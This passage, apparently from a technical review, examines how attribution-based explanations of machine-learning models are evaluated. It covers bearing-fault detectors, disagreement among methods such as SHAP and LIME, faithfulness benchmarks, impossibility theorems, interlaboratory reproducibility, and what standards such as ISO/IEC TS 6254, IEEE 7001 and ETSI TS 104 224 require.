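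The score is the same share used in the beam test, but R is now the set of frequencies a specialist would examine. Decker and colleagues used the fault frequency and ten harmonics, with a margin of 2% on either side of each because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula. For the example bearing, the lowest band is 73.5–76.5 Hz and the highest is 808.5–841.5 Hz. If the absolute values of all the attributions sum to 0.80 and those inside the bands sum to 0.36, the share is 45%.

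A report would have to state the test settings because they affect whether 45% is a good result. The eleven bands together cover 198 Hz. If the attribution were spread evenly across the spectrum, 0.6% of it would fall inside the bands with a spectrum up to 32,000 Hz, but 20% would if the tester cut the spectrum off at 1,000 Hz. Recording length also matters. The quarter-second recordings in this study give spectral lines 4 Hz apart, so for the example bearing at 900 revolutions per minute, no line falls within 2% of 45 Hz. The tester would have to count the nearest line or use longer recordings.

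The data came from Paderborn University. Three networks were trained on 10,950 recordings of healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, and tested on bearings with real damage from accelerated wear. The table gives the share of faults detected by each network and by a simple rule that raises an alarm when the envelope has enough energy at the fault frequency and its harmonics.

| Detector | Artificial damage, 1,500 rpm | Real damage, 1,500 rpm | Real damage, 900 rpm |
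|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Envelope rule | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

The networks' attributions hinted at which would handle real faults best, while their results on artificial faults did not. Decker and colleagues applied four attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, to 200 recordings per network. On faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the convolutional network's attributions agreed best with bearing physics, followed by those of the recurrent and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order on real damage at the same speed. This is encouraging, though with only three networks an unrelated score would give the same order one time in six. The envelope rule's lead at 900 revolutions per minute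 is less impressive than it looks, because the team tuned its threshold separately for each data set and about a third of its alarms at that speed were false.

All three networks had low scores on faults that the envelope rule missed. They had used some other sign of damage, possibly a real one, so a low score does not always count against a model.

Other vibration studies make the comparison less formally. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022) examined one random recording per condition and found, for instance, that the network recognised misalignment mainly from vibration at twice the shaft frequency, a textbook symptom. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, tested artificial signals before a motor with an imbalance. One class of artificial signals contained a sine wave of rising frequency, and the other contained the same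 wave with its peaks cut off at ±0.7. Cutting the peaks adds multiples of the basic frequency, so they expected attributions to highlight those, and they compared the resulting maps by eye. But cutting the peaks also weakens the basic frequency, by about 19% for a wave of amplitude 1. A network could rely on that weakening instead, and a map that correctly highlighted the basic frequency would then appear to be wrong.

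*Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) uses simulated resonances instead of single frequencies as the concepts in its explanations. Where physics supplies no characteristic frequency, engineers have to test an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks as most important. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) hides the parts of the vibration spectrogram with the highest attributions and compares the classifier's loss of confidence with the effect of hiding random parts. For predictions of remaining life, simulated engines come closest to providing a known answer, because the people running the simulation know which component is wearing out.

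### Why a correct explanation can look wrong

Agreement with physics is a poor basis for choosing an explanation method, because the network may not have learned the physics. Suppose a laboratory recorded its damaged bearings on a test rig with a 50 Hz mains hum and its healthy bearings on a rig without it. A network trained on these recordings could learn to detect the hum and ignore the bearing. A faithful attribution would then peak at 50 Hz and score close to zero on the bearing check. A useless program that marked 75 Hz and its multiples on every recording, without using the network, would score 100%. A team that picked the method with the highest score would adopt the useless program and never find out about the hum.

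*Statistics and explainability* (Ghidini, 2024) warns of the same problem in image classification. It proposes defining an explanation as a statistical quantity with a true value, such as the average change in a model's output when one input varies. Under this definition, an odd-looking estimate is wrong only if it is far from the true value. Haufe and colleagues add that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a real pattern they do not know about, or accept a wrong one because it matches what they already believe. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), who want explanations to support certification, also warn that post-hoc justifications can create a false sense of understanding.

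The order of the tests therefore matters. Until a tester has evidence that an explanation method reflects the model, a physics score could reflect the quality of either one. Known-answer tests can supply some of that evidence if they include deliberately flawed models. For example, a tester could add a 50 Hz hum to every training recording of a damaged bearing, confirm that the network stops detecting faults without it, and then require the attributions to peak at 50 Hz.

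Decker and colleagues report a naturally occurring case of this kind. The convolutional network detected a real fault from the peak at the fault frequency. The fully connected network missed the same fault, and its attributions peaked at several frequencies unrelated to the bearing. If those attributions are faithful, they are useful to an engineer because they show that the network relied on irrelevant frequencies.

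## Why scores from different studies cannot be compared

Suppose two teams explain the same bearing-fault detector, and one reports a faithfulness score of 0.8 and the other 0.5. Even if neither team made a mistake, the gap could come from different explanation methods, different measures of faithfulness, or different settings for the same measure.

### Explanation methods disagree about the same prediction

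Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare the attribution values directly, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

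Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of input pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

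The same two explanations can get different "agreement" scores depending on which measure a study uses. Suppose one method attributes +12 MPa of a concrete's strength to cement, +6 to age, −4 to water and +2 to plasticiser, and another attributes +14, +6, −7 and +3 to the same inputs in the same order. For the top three inputs, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement and signed rank agreement are only 0.33. Across all four inputs, the rank correlation is 0.8 and the pairwise agreement is 0.83.

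The agreement expected by chance also varies. If two methods ranked seven inputs at random, their top fives would share 71% of their inputs on average (feature agreement), but only 14% would also be in the same position (rank agreement). Krishna and colleagues compared top fives on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with seven inputs per person. They found more feature agreement than rank agreement, but part of that difference would be expected even from random rankings.

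Other results are harder to dismiss. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation on several records. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both gave attributions to the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

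Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure an effect per unit of input, whereas the other two methods also take account of the input's value, so the two pairs would differ even on a linear model.

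Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if they treat absent inputs in the same way and use the same reference input, path from the reference to the record, and distribution of changes. Their protocol first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method replaces absent inputs and how it credits interactions, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. Even an input that enters the model linearly can get different attributions if it is correlated with other inputs.

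The study closest to civil engineering is *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares ways of altering radar images for models that detect floods. It treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning against trusting a single explanation, and notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. Schuster and Boge make the same point and conclude that each method must be stable on its own before agreement between methods counts as evidence. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods can fail in the same way. For example, two methods that both use zeros as the reference will both test a model for concrete mixes on a mix with no water.

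*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. Users may then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement that the model was trained to produce is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Scores also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions and finds that their explanations disagree. One reason, according to Caraker and colleagues, is that boosted decision trees give more weight to whichever of two correlated inputs happens to be picked first in training. They calculated that, in theory, this input's attribution exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The factor is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9, although their experiments pointed to a smaller one.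 In random forests the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Two studies of the same concrete data could therefore rank the same inputs differently because one used boosted trees and the other a forest.

Practitioners have no agreed way to settle conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to decide. KernelSHAP, which participants chose in two thirds of its disagreements with other methods, did about as well as guessing in the time-series tests by Turbé and colleagues.

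### Measures disagree about which method is best

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested on a large scale whether engineers could choose between explanation methods by scoring each one for faithfulness. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 measures to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that trace an object's surface). It covers 7,560 combinations of model, data set, method and measure.

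The table shows how seven of the eleven faithfulness measures ranked three methods on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. LRP Attention adapts LRP to transformers, networks that weigh the parts of an input against each other.

| Measure | LRP Attention | LRP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
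| Pixel flipping | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| Insertion | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Deletion | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Infidelity | 6 | 15 | 17 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Sufficiency | 17 | 1 | 8 |

A study that used pixel flipping, which is a form of deletion, would recommend LRP Attention and reject LRP. A study that used sufficiency would do the opposite. Both could truthfully report that they had measured faithfulness. (LRP Attention's ranks also rest on fewer models, because it works on only one of the three network types tested for each kind of data.)

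Klein and colleagues checked whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The measures usually did for KernelSHAP and two other relatives of SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including occlusion (which covers part of the image and records the change in output) and the gradient multiplied by the input. The disagreement was similar across network types and data sets.

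Agreement between measures can also be misleading. The three complexity measures in LATEC agreed almost perfectly, yet they gave maps with one compact highlighted region higher complexity scores than maps of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues suspect this happens because all three measures treat each pixel separately, without accounting for whether highlighted pixels are next to each other. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients averaged over many references, was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability but came last on all three complexity measures for images.

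Klein and colleagues also compared their findings with 18 earlier studies. Grad-CAM had scored well in some of these and poorly in others. Klein and colleagues ranked KernelSHAP low, which contradicts the result of Bhatt and colleagues, who used smaller images.

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found the same pattern on other data. Two faithfulness measures did not correlate with any of the others. They also did not reliably distinguish between the explanation methods, so they may have been mostly noise.

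LATEC ranks the methods on each measure separately, then reports the average rank and its spread, which avoids averaging correlations with squared errors. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses a similar scheme. But a rank depends on which other methods are compared. Ranking third among 17 methods is different from ranking third among six, and adding a method can change the order of the average ranks. Klein and colleagues accept that a rank also doesn't show whether even the best method is good enough, which matters to anyone who has to set a threshold.

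### One measure, several rankings

Even studies that use the same measure can rank methods differently, because the ranking can depend on what replaces the removed inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one network throughout. The measure was AOPC, the average fall in the output as the tester removes inputs. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when the replacement was the data set's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when the replacement was random colours. Plain gradients and deep Taylor decomposition tied with the average colour, while plain gradients scored higher with random colours.

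The order of removal mattered even more. Some researchers remove the least important pixels first, so the output should fall slowly if the explanation is good. When Tomsett and colleagues did this, the ranking of the methods reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP came third, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. An edge detector does not use any information about the network, but it gives low importance to large areas of a single colour, such as sky, and painting over these areas removes little that a classifier needs.

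A single name can therefore cover several measures. Picard and colleagues found the same for deletion, on larger photographs.

### What the toolkits and benchmarks cover

Shared software should remove some of these differences. Quantus is a library of published measures that researchers can run on their own models. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) used it for the experiments in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They list its six categories as faithfulness, robustness (another word for stability), localisation, randomisation, complexity and axioms. Localisation measures check whether the attribution falls inside a region someone has marked, and axiomatic measures check mathematical properties, such as whether the attributions add up to the prediction.

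A benchmark fixes some of the choices of data, model and settings that a library leaves to the user. OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, offers standard tests of faithfulness, stability and related properties for tabular data, mostly data about people, such as credit and criminal-justice records. M4, from 2023, covers images and text. LATEC publishes its 326,790 attribution maps and 378,000 scores so others can study the measures without repeating the computation.

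None of these benchmarks includes structural tests or machine-sensor records. The nearest material in LATEC is a set of aerial photographs and two sets of point clouds. The point clouds have the same format as a laser scan of a bridge, but were made from computer models of everyday objects. The engine-noise recordings used by Turbé and colleagues are closer to what a maintenance engineer works with. An engineering team can run Quantus on its own data, but then has no published results to compare with.

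Data explains only part of the gap. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, counted more than ten measures of prediction quality in the papers it reviewed, but found that researchers had paid much less attention to evaluating explanations. A shortage of measures is not the cause, since the survey also cites a review that lists 37 measures for explanations. In *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (2021), Verma, Lahiri and colleagues criticized the field for lacking both standard benchmarks and an agreed measure. The field now has several benchmarks but still no agreed measure.

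LATEC's rankings carried over fairly well between data sets and network types as long as the kind of data stayed the same, but they changed a lot between kinds of data. KernelSHAP, for example, was near the bottom on images but in the middle on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. The results for photographs are therefore a poor guide to vibration recordings. Engineers also cannot assume that a ranking will hold when the network changes within their own field. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that the reproducibility of attribution maps across network types was consistently low in medical imaging.

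### Testing the measures

If measures conflict, someone has to evaluate them. Without a known correct explanation, nobody can check directly whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed from psychological testing the idea that a test with inconsistent results cannot be valid, although a consistent one may still be invalid.

They treated each photograph as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and asked how well the judges agreed. Krippendorff's alpha gives the answer as one number:

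$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the disagreement observed between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the average colour as the replacement, and it fell to 0.22 with random colours. Without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually steady, the two values were 0.37 and 0.13.

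A low alpha can also occur with a sound measure, because one method may really be better on frogs and another on trucks. Either way, an average over many records is little help in deciding which explanation to trust for the next one. Tomsett and colleagues also compared measures with each other and found that, for SHAP, the correlation between AOPC and a measure based on removing one pixel at a time was 0.00. They tested one network and one data set, and present the results only as proof that such measures can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later applied two of the same reliability tests to other measures for images.

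Hedström and colleagues developed a more general procedure called MetaQuantus. It first makes changes too small to alter the model's prediction, such as multiplying every parameter by a random number very close to 1. The measure's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same. MetaQuantus then makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should make the scores worse. It averages four results, two for each kind of change, into an overall score between 0 and 1.

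On a standard set of photographs, none of the ten measures tested reached 1. Pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48. The 0.48 makes faithfulness correlation look more consistent than its rankings were. After small changes, it gave an explanation method the same rank only 33 to 34% of the time, and random rankings of the three methods compared would have matched 33% of the time.

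However, a measure can hardly reach a total of 1, because one of the four results is an average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores have changed. If small changes push the scores up and down at random, these p-values average about 0.5, and most of the measures scored close to that.

Requiring worse scores after large changes also causes a problem. In a linear concrete model, exact contributions have an infidelity of zero. If someone scrambles the coefficients and recomputes the exact contributions, the infidelity is still zero because the new explanation fits the new model perfectly. A correct measure of faithfulness would give both explanations the same score, and MetaQuantus would penalize the measure for this.

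### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even with better measures, attributions could not reliably answer some questions about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

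The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near the record. Suppose a designer has a mix with 400 kg of cement, the reference has 280 kg, and the attribution for cement is +12 MPa. The designer wants to know whether to add more. In one model, the predicted strength rises steadily by 0.1 MPa per kilogram. In another, it rises by 15 MPa between 280 and 370 kg, then falls by 0.1 MPa per kilogram. Both models give cement an attribution of +12 MPa at 400 kg, so the designer cannot tell from the attribution whether more cement would raise or lower the predicted strength.

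Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss also reaches 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

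The result requires that the input vary continuously around the record and that the reference include values outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any way near the record and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Attributions answer the designer's question correctly for linear models, which do not meet it.

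A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on standard data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as random guessing.

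Later papers sometimes misquote the theorem. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, but Caraker and colleagues write that the theorem shows the two cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it in similar terms. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP values are wrong. In the example, +12 MPa is the correct contribution of cement relative to the reference mix, but the designer shouldn't use it to predict the effect of the next 10 kg. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, which the designer can do by running it at 390 and 410 kg and comparing the predictions.

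Caraker and colleagues proved an impossibility result about a different problem, in which rankings of correlated inputs change when the model is retrained. Their result does not apply to a single model that an engineer has frozen, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still does.

### Benchmarks without a correct answer

Freiesleben and König argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) that much of this benchmarking is misconceived. They define a benchmark as an objective comparison of competitors by a standard that everyone accepts. Image classifiers can be compared this way because each photograph has a correct label, but explanations usually have no such label. Researchers have instead defined properties that seem desirable, designed methods to score well on them, and then scored other people's methods by the same standard, even though those methods were often built for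 other purposes. Freiesleben and König call the result advertisement space. RISE is an example, since it overlaps with the deletion and insertion measures that its inventors published with it.

A correct explanation can score badly when it is judged against what people expect it to show. The Pointing Game, a localisation measure, checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object in the picture. Wang and Wang trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits, so the exact contribution of every pixel was known, and the explanations scored 100%. They then changed the model so that one pixel in the top left corner added the same large amount to its output for every digit. The predictions stayed the same, with an accuracy of 79.51%, and the explanations were still exact, but the Pointing Game score dropped to 0%.

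Freiesleben and König see two solutions. Researchers can give up benchmarks and judge explanations qualitatively, or they can define each benchmark by the explanation's purpose and measure how well the explanation serves it. For example, if the purpose is to estimate a definite quantity, they can compare methods by speed and accuracy.

The second route works where someone can find out the answer. To learn whether raising an input would raise a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of a record, varied that input over a range around its actual value, and ran the model on each copy. This gave them a correct answer about the model without human judgement. A team that wants explanations to reveal shortcuts in a vibration monitor can likewise get a known answer by planting a 50 Hz hum.

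If benchmarks depend on what an explanation is for, no method is best overall. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactuals. If the purpose is to tell people what they could change to get a different decision, age should not appear, because nobody can become younger. If the purpose is to help them contest the decision, age can appear, because age discrimination may be a good reason to contest it. Likewise, a concrete designer who wants to know what to change in a mix needs a different benchmark from an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an input at all. The lack of an overall best method seems acceptable, since a certification body would need to know the purpose anyway before it could say what score is good enough.

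### What an interlaboratory trial would need

Engineers who measure physical quantities faced a similar problem long ago. Two laboratories that test the same concrete rarely get the same strength, so the people who write test standards need to know how much results can differ when the tests are done properly. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one operator in one laboratory tests identical items with the same method and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items, using their own operators and equipment.

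An interlaboratory trial measures both. An organiser makes a uniform batch of specimens and sends several to each laboratory, together with a written procedure. Each laboratory tests its specimens and reports the results. The organiser investigates outliers, then separates the spread within laboratories, s_r, from the spread between them, s_L:

$$s_R^2=s_r^2+s_L^2$$

Here s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. Two results from different laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 s_R in 95% of cases, and two from the same laboratory by less than 2.8 s_r.

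Suppose three laboratories test two cylinders each and report 39 and 41 MPa, 43 and 45 MPa, and 36 and 38 MPa. (Real trials usually have more laboratories, often 8 to 15.) The variance within each laboratory is 2, so s_r is 1.4 MPa. The laboratory averages of 40, 44 and 37 MPa have a variance of 12.3. Scatter within laboratories accounts for 1 of this, leaving 11.3 for s_L², so s_R is 3.7 MPa. A second test in the same laboratory should fall within about 4 MPa of the first, but one from another laboratory could differ by 10 MPa.

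The same calculation applies to scores for explanations. Three teams receive the same concrete model, the same mix and the same explanation, which ranks cement first, then age, then plasticiser. The procedure specifies only that they report the deletion area. One team uses the reference mix with 280 kg of cement and gets 0.33. Another uses the one with 370 kg and gets 0.47. The third uses 280 kg but takes the plain average of the outputs after each replacement, and gets 0.17. Each team would get the same score if it repeated the calculation, so s_r is zero. But s_R is 0.15, and scores from different teams could differ by about 0.4, which is more than the 0.33 between the best and worst possible explanations of this mix under the first team's settings.

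Tomsett and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues, each tested measures within a single team. An interlaboratory trial would need several teams and a specimen that stays the same as it passes between them. For explanations, the specimen would be a file containing the frozen model, the records and, in the first round, the attributions. Differences between the teams' scores would then come only from how they computed them. In a second round, the teams would compute the attributions themselves with a named method, which would add variation from sampling and software. If they also retrained the model, the trial would test the whole process, but the results would no longer concern a single product.

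The written procedure would have to state everything that has changed rankings so far: the reference input, the order and number of removals, the output being measured, the rule for calculating the area and the number of random samples. It should not fix the random seed for the repeat runs, because identical seeds would make repeatability look perfect. The teams should also write their own code, because if they all used Quantus, they would share any error in it and the trial would be a weak test of the written procedure.

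The organiser would include good, mediocre and random explanations, since a measure may distinguish good explanations from random ones and still misjudge mediocre ones. At least one specimen should have a known correct score, so that the trial can check whether the teams' scores are right as well as whether they agree. A linear formula with a stated reference would do, because anyone can work out its exact contributions and its deletion area by hand. Laboratories use certified reference materials for the same purpose.

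## What general standards say about explainability

The organiser of an interlaboratory trial needs a written procedure and would naturally look for one in the standards that apply to all industries. Several of these standards define explainability, classify the methods and specify what developers should document, but none sets a minimum score for an explanation.

The verbs in a standard show how binding each provision is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the document must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. A document can therefore contain strict requirements even if following it is voluntary, and a long, detailed document does not necessarily contain any requirements.

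### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The most detailed of these documents is TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, about ten months after the planned date. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, wrote it. Its scope covers explainability methods and guidance on where they apply, from a system's first design to its retirement.

TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Those reasons may be rationales, which identify causes that affected the system's decision, or justifications, which give enough information to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used that information.

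Under TS 6254, evidence that justifies a model's output can count as an explanation even if the model did not use it. For example, a network might report bearing damage because it detected a 50 Hz mains hum, while the screen shows the operator a vibration peak at 75 Hz, the bearing's fault frequency. TS 6254 also allows an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may help an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it would mislead an engineer checking what a model relies on. A buyer who asks for explanations "in line with TS 6254" should therefore specify rationales.

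TS 6254 separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box shows outsiders only its outputs, and an opaque box has no structure that a person could read. A supplier's small decision tree is closed if customers can only send it inputs and receive predictions, but it isn't opaque. A large neural network is opaque even if the supplier hands over every parameter. An inspector may want to compute integrated gradients because a network is opaque, but needs the supplier to provide access to its internals to do so.

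The definition that comes closest to a measure is that of behavioural accuracy, the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the system's actual decisions. The definition has no formula, but an obvious one for a classifier is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[e(x_j)=f(x_j)\bigr]$$

where f(xⱼ) is the system's decision on record j, e(xⱼ) is the decision that someone would reach from the explanation, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a list of rules leads to the network's own answer on 93 of 100 bearing recordings, B is 0.93.

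A tester would still have to decide which records to use, who works out the answer from the explanation, and how close a numerical answer must be to the model's prediction to count as a match. Wrong attributions can also score perfectly, because any set of contributions that adds up to the right total gives the right prediction.

Guidance on evaluating explanations takes up about two of the 65 pages in TS 6254, under the heading "Evaluation of the explainability component". The clause on explanation methods takes up 25. No heading mentions a specific measure, test procedure or limit, and the clause on symbols lists five abbreviations and no mathematical symbols. Two headings contain the word "requirements", both in a clause on the technical constraints of explanation methods. An engineer can use TS 6254 to decide what kind of explanation to ask for and who it should serve, but would have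 to supply the measure, the reference input and the threshold.

The last annex covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft, these included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that these concerns are justified, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

### Explainability in the ISO/IEC 25000 series

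The ISO/IEC 25000 series divides software and data quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics, and assigns measures to them. Failure rate, for example, measures software maturity. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts the software model to AI systems. It adds transparency as a sub-characteristic of usability but does not list explainability separately. As a quality model, it lists the qualities to consider and leaves formulas and thresholds to other documents.

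Trenta, in *ISO/IEC 25000 and AI Product Quality Measurement Perspectives*, places explainability under transparency and tries to write a measure for it in the format of the series. Trenta argues that a general measure would be of little practical use, because the result depends on how someone built the model, and one count of possible implementations exceeds 82,000. Each measurement therefore has to carry its settings with it:

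$$M_{ij}=M_{ij}\bigl(\text{method},\ \text{algorithm}(\text{library},\text{parameters}),\ \text{training}(\text{dataset},\text{process})\bigr)$$

Here M is the result of measure j for characteristic i. Results that share a method, library and training form a family with its own code. The benchmark for a family is the best value anyone has obtained in a given period, such as a year. Trenta also limits each measure to a stated range of records, since an explanation that works for one kind of company may fail for another whose industry was missing from the training data.

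The proposed measure of explainability is the set of Shapley values. But Shapley values are themselves an explanation, and their size doesn't show how good it is. A contribution of +12 MPa from cement is not a better result than +6 MPa, so there is no "best value" for a benchmark to record. The format would work better for a score computed from the explanation, such as normalised AOPC. Even then, the reference input doesn't have its own entry and would have to go under "parameters", where teams could easily forget to report it.

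### Documents from IEEE, NIST and DIN

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The levels for users are as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
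|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive material for practising with the system |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

An assessor can check most of these levels by inspection, for example by asking the system why it just stopped and seeing whether it answers. Under IEEE 7001, the information should also be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, which would rule out showing the 75 Hz peak for an alarm that the mains hum triggered. But the levels describe which functions a system offers and include no measure of faithfulness, so the assessor cannot use them to determine whether the answer is true.

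IEEE 2894, published in 2024, is a guide, which in IEEE's terms means it suggests approaches without requiring or recommending any one of them. It describes an architecture for explainable AI, the categories of methods, the situations that call for them and ways to evaluate them in real applications. A company could use its evaluation methods, but the guide sets no binding limits for a product to meet.

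The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312) in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, and those reasons should make sense to their audience and correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The third principle, explanation accuracy, is the same as faithfulness. NIST distinguishes it from decision accuracy, and notes that researchers had established measures for decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. The document is a research report, so it sets no requirements for products.

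DIN SPEC 92001-3, published by the German standards body DIN in 2023, is a guide to promoting explainability over an AI system's life cycle. It starts with the sources of opacity, then considers which explanations could reduce the effects of that opacity, and for whom. A DIN SPEC can appear within months because a small consortium writes it without the full consensus that a DIN standard needs.

### ETSI's requirements for documentation and logging

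The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has gone further towards firm requirements. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025) uses the word "explicability" and compares it to showing your working.

ETSI requires developers to document the system's purpose, the source and purpose of each dataset, and who is liable for correcting errors. The statement of the system's purpose must be unambiguous, complete and clear to a layperson. A method for checking data quality is only "strongly recommended". Developers must also specify which events the running system logs, and each log entry must identify what triggered the event. ETSI doesn't ask for a detailed record of every decision, because that could overload a fast system.

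The precision and recall formulas in TS 104 224 measure the system's decisions, not its explanations. In ETSI's example, an image shows twelve dogs and ten cats, and the system labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%. The designer has to publish the measure and the level the system should meet, but ETSI doesn't set that level. Another formula adds up the "trust values" of a system's parts, but nobody can apply it yet because ETSI leaves how to determine those values for further study.

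The specification describes explanation methods in about a page but doesn't require any. It notes that they have helped uncover misleading patterns in training data. A bearing-fault detector could probably meet all the requirements without anyone computing an attribution. Good documentation might still reveal the 50 Hz hum if it recorded that the damaged and healthy bearings came from different test rigs.

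### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. Providers are organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and bring it to market under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include, for example, hiring, law enforcement, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

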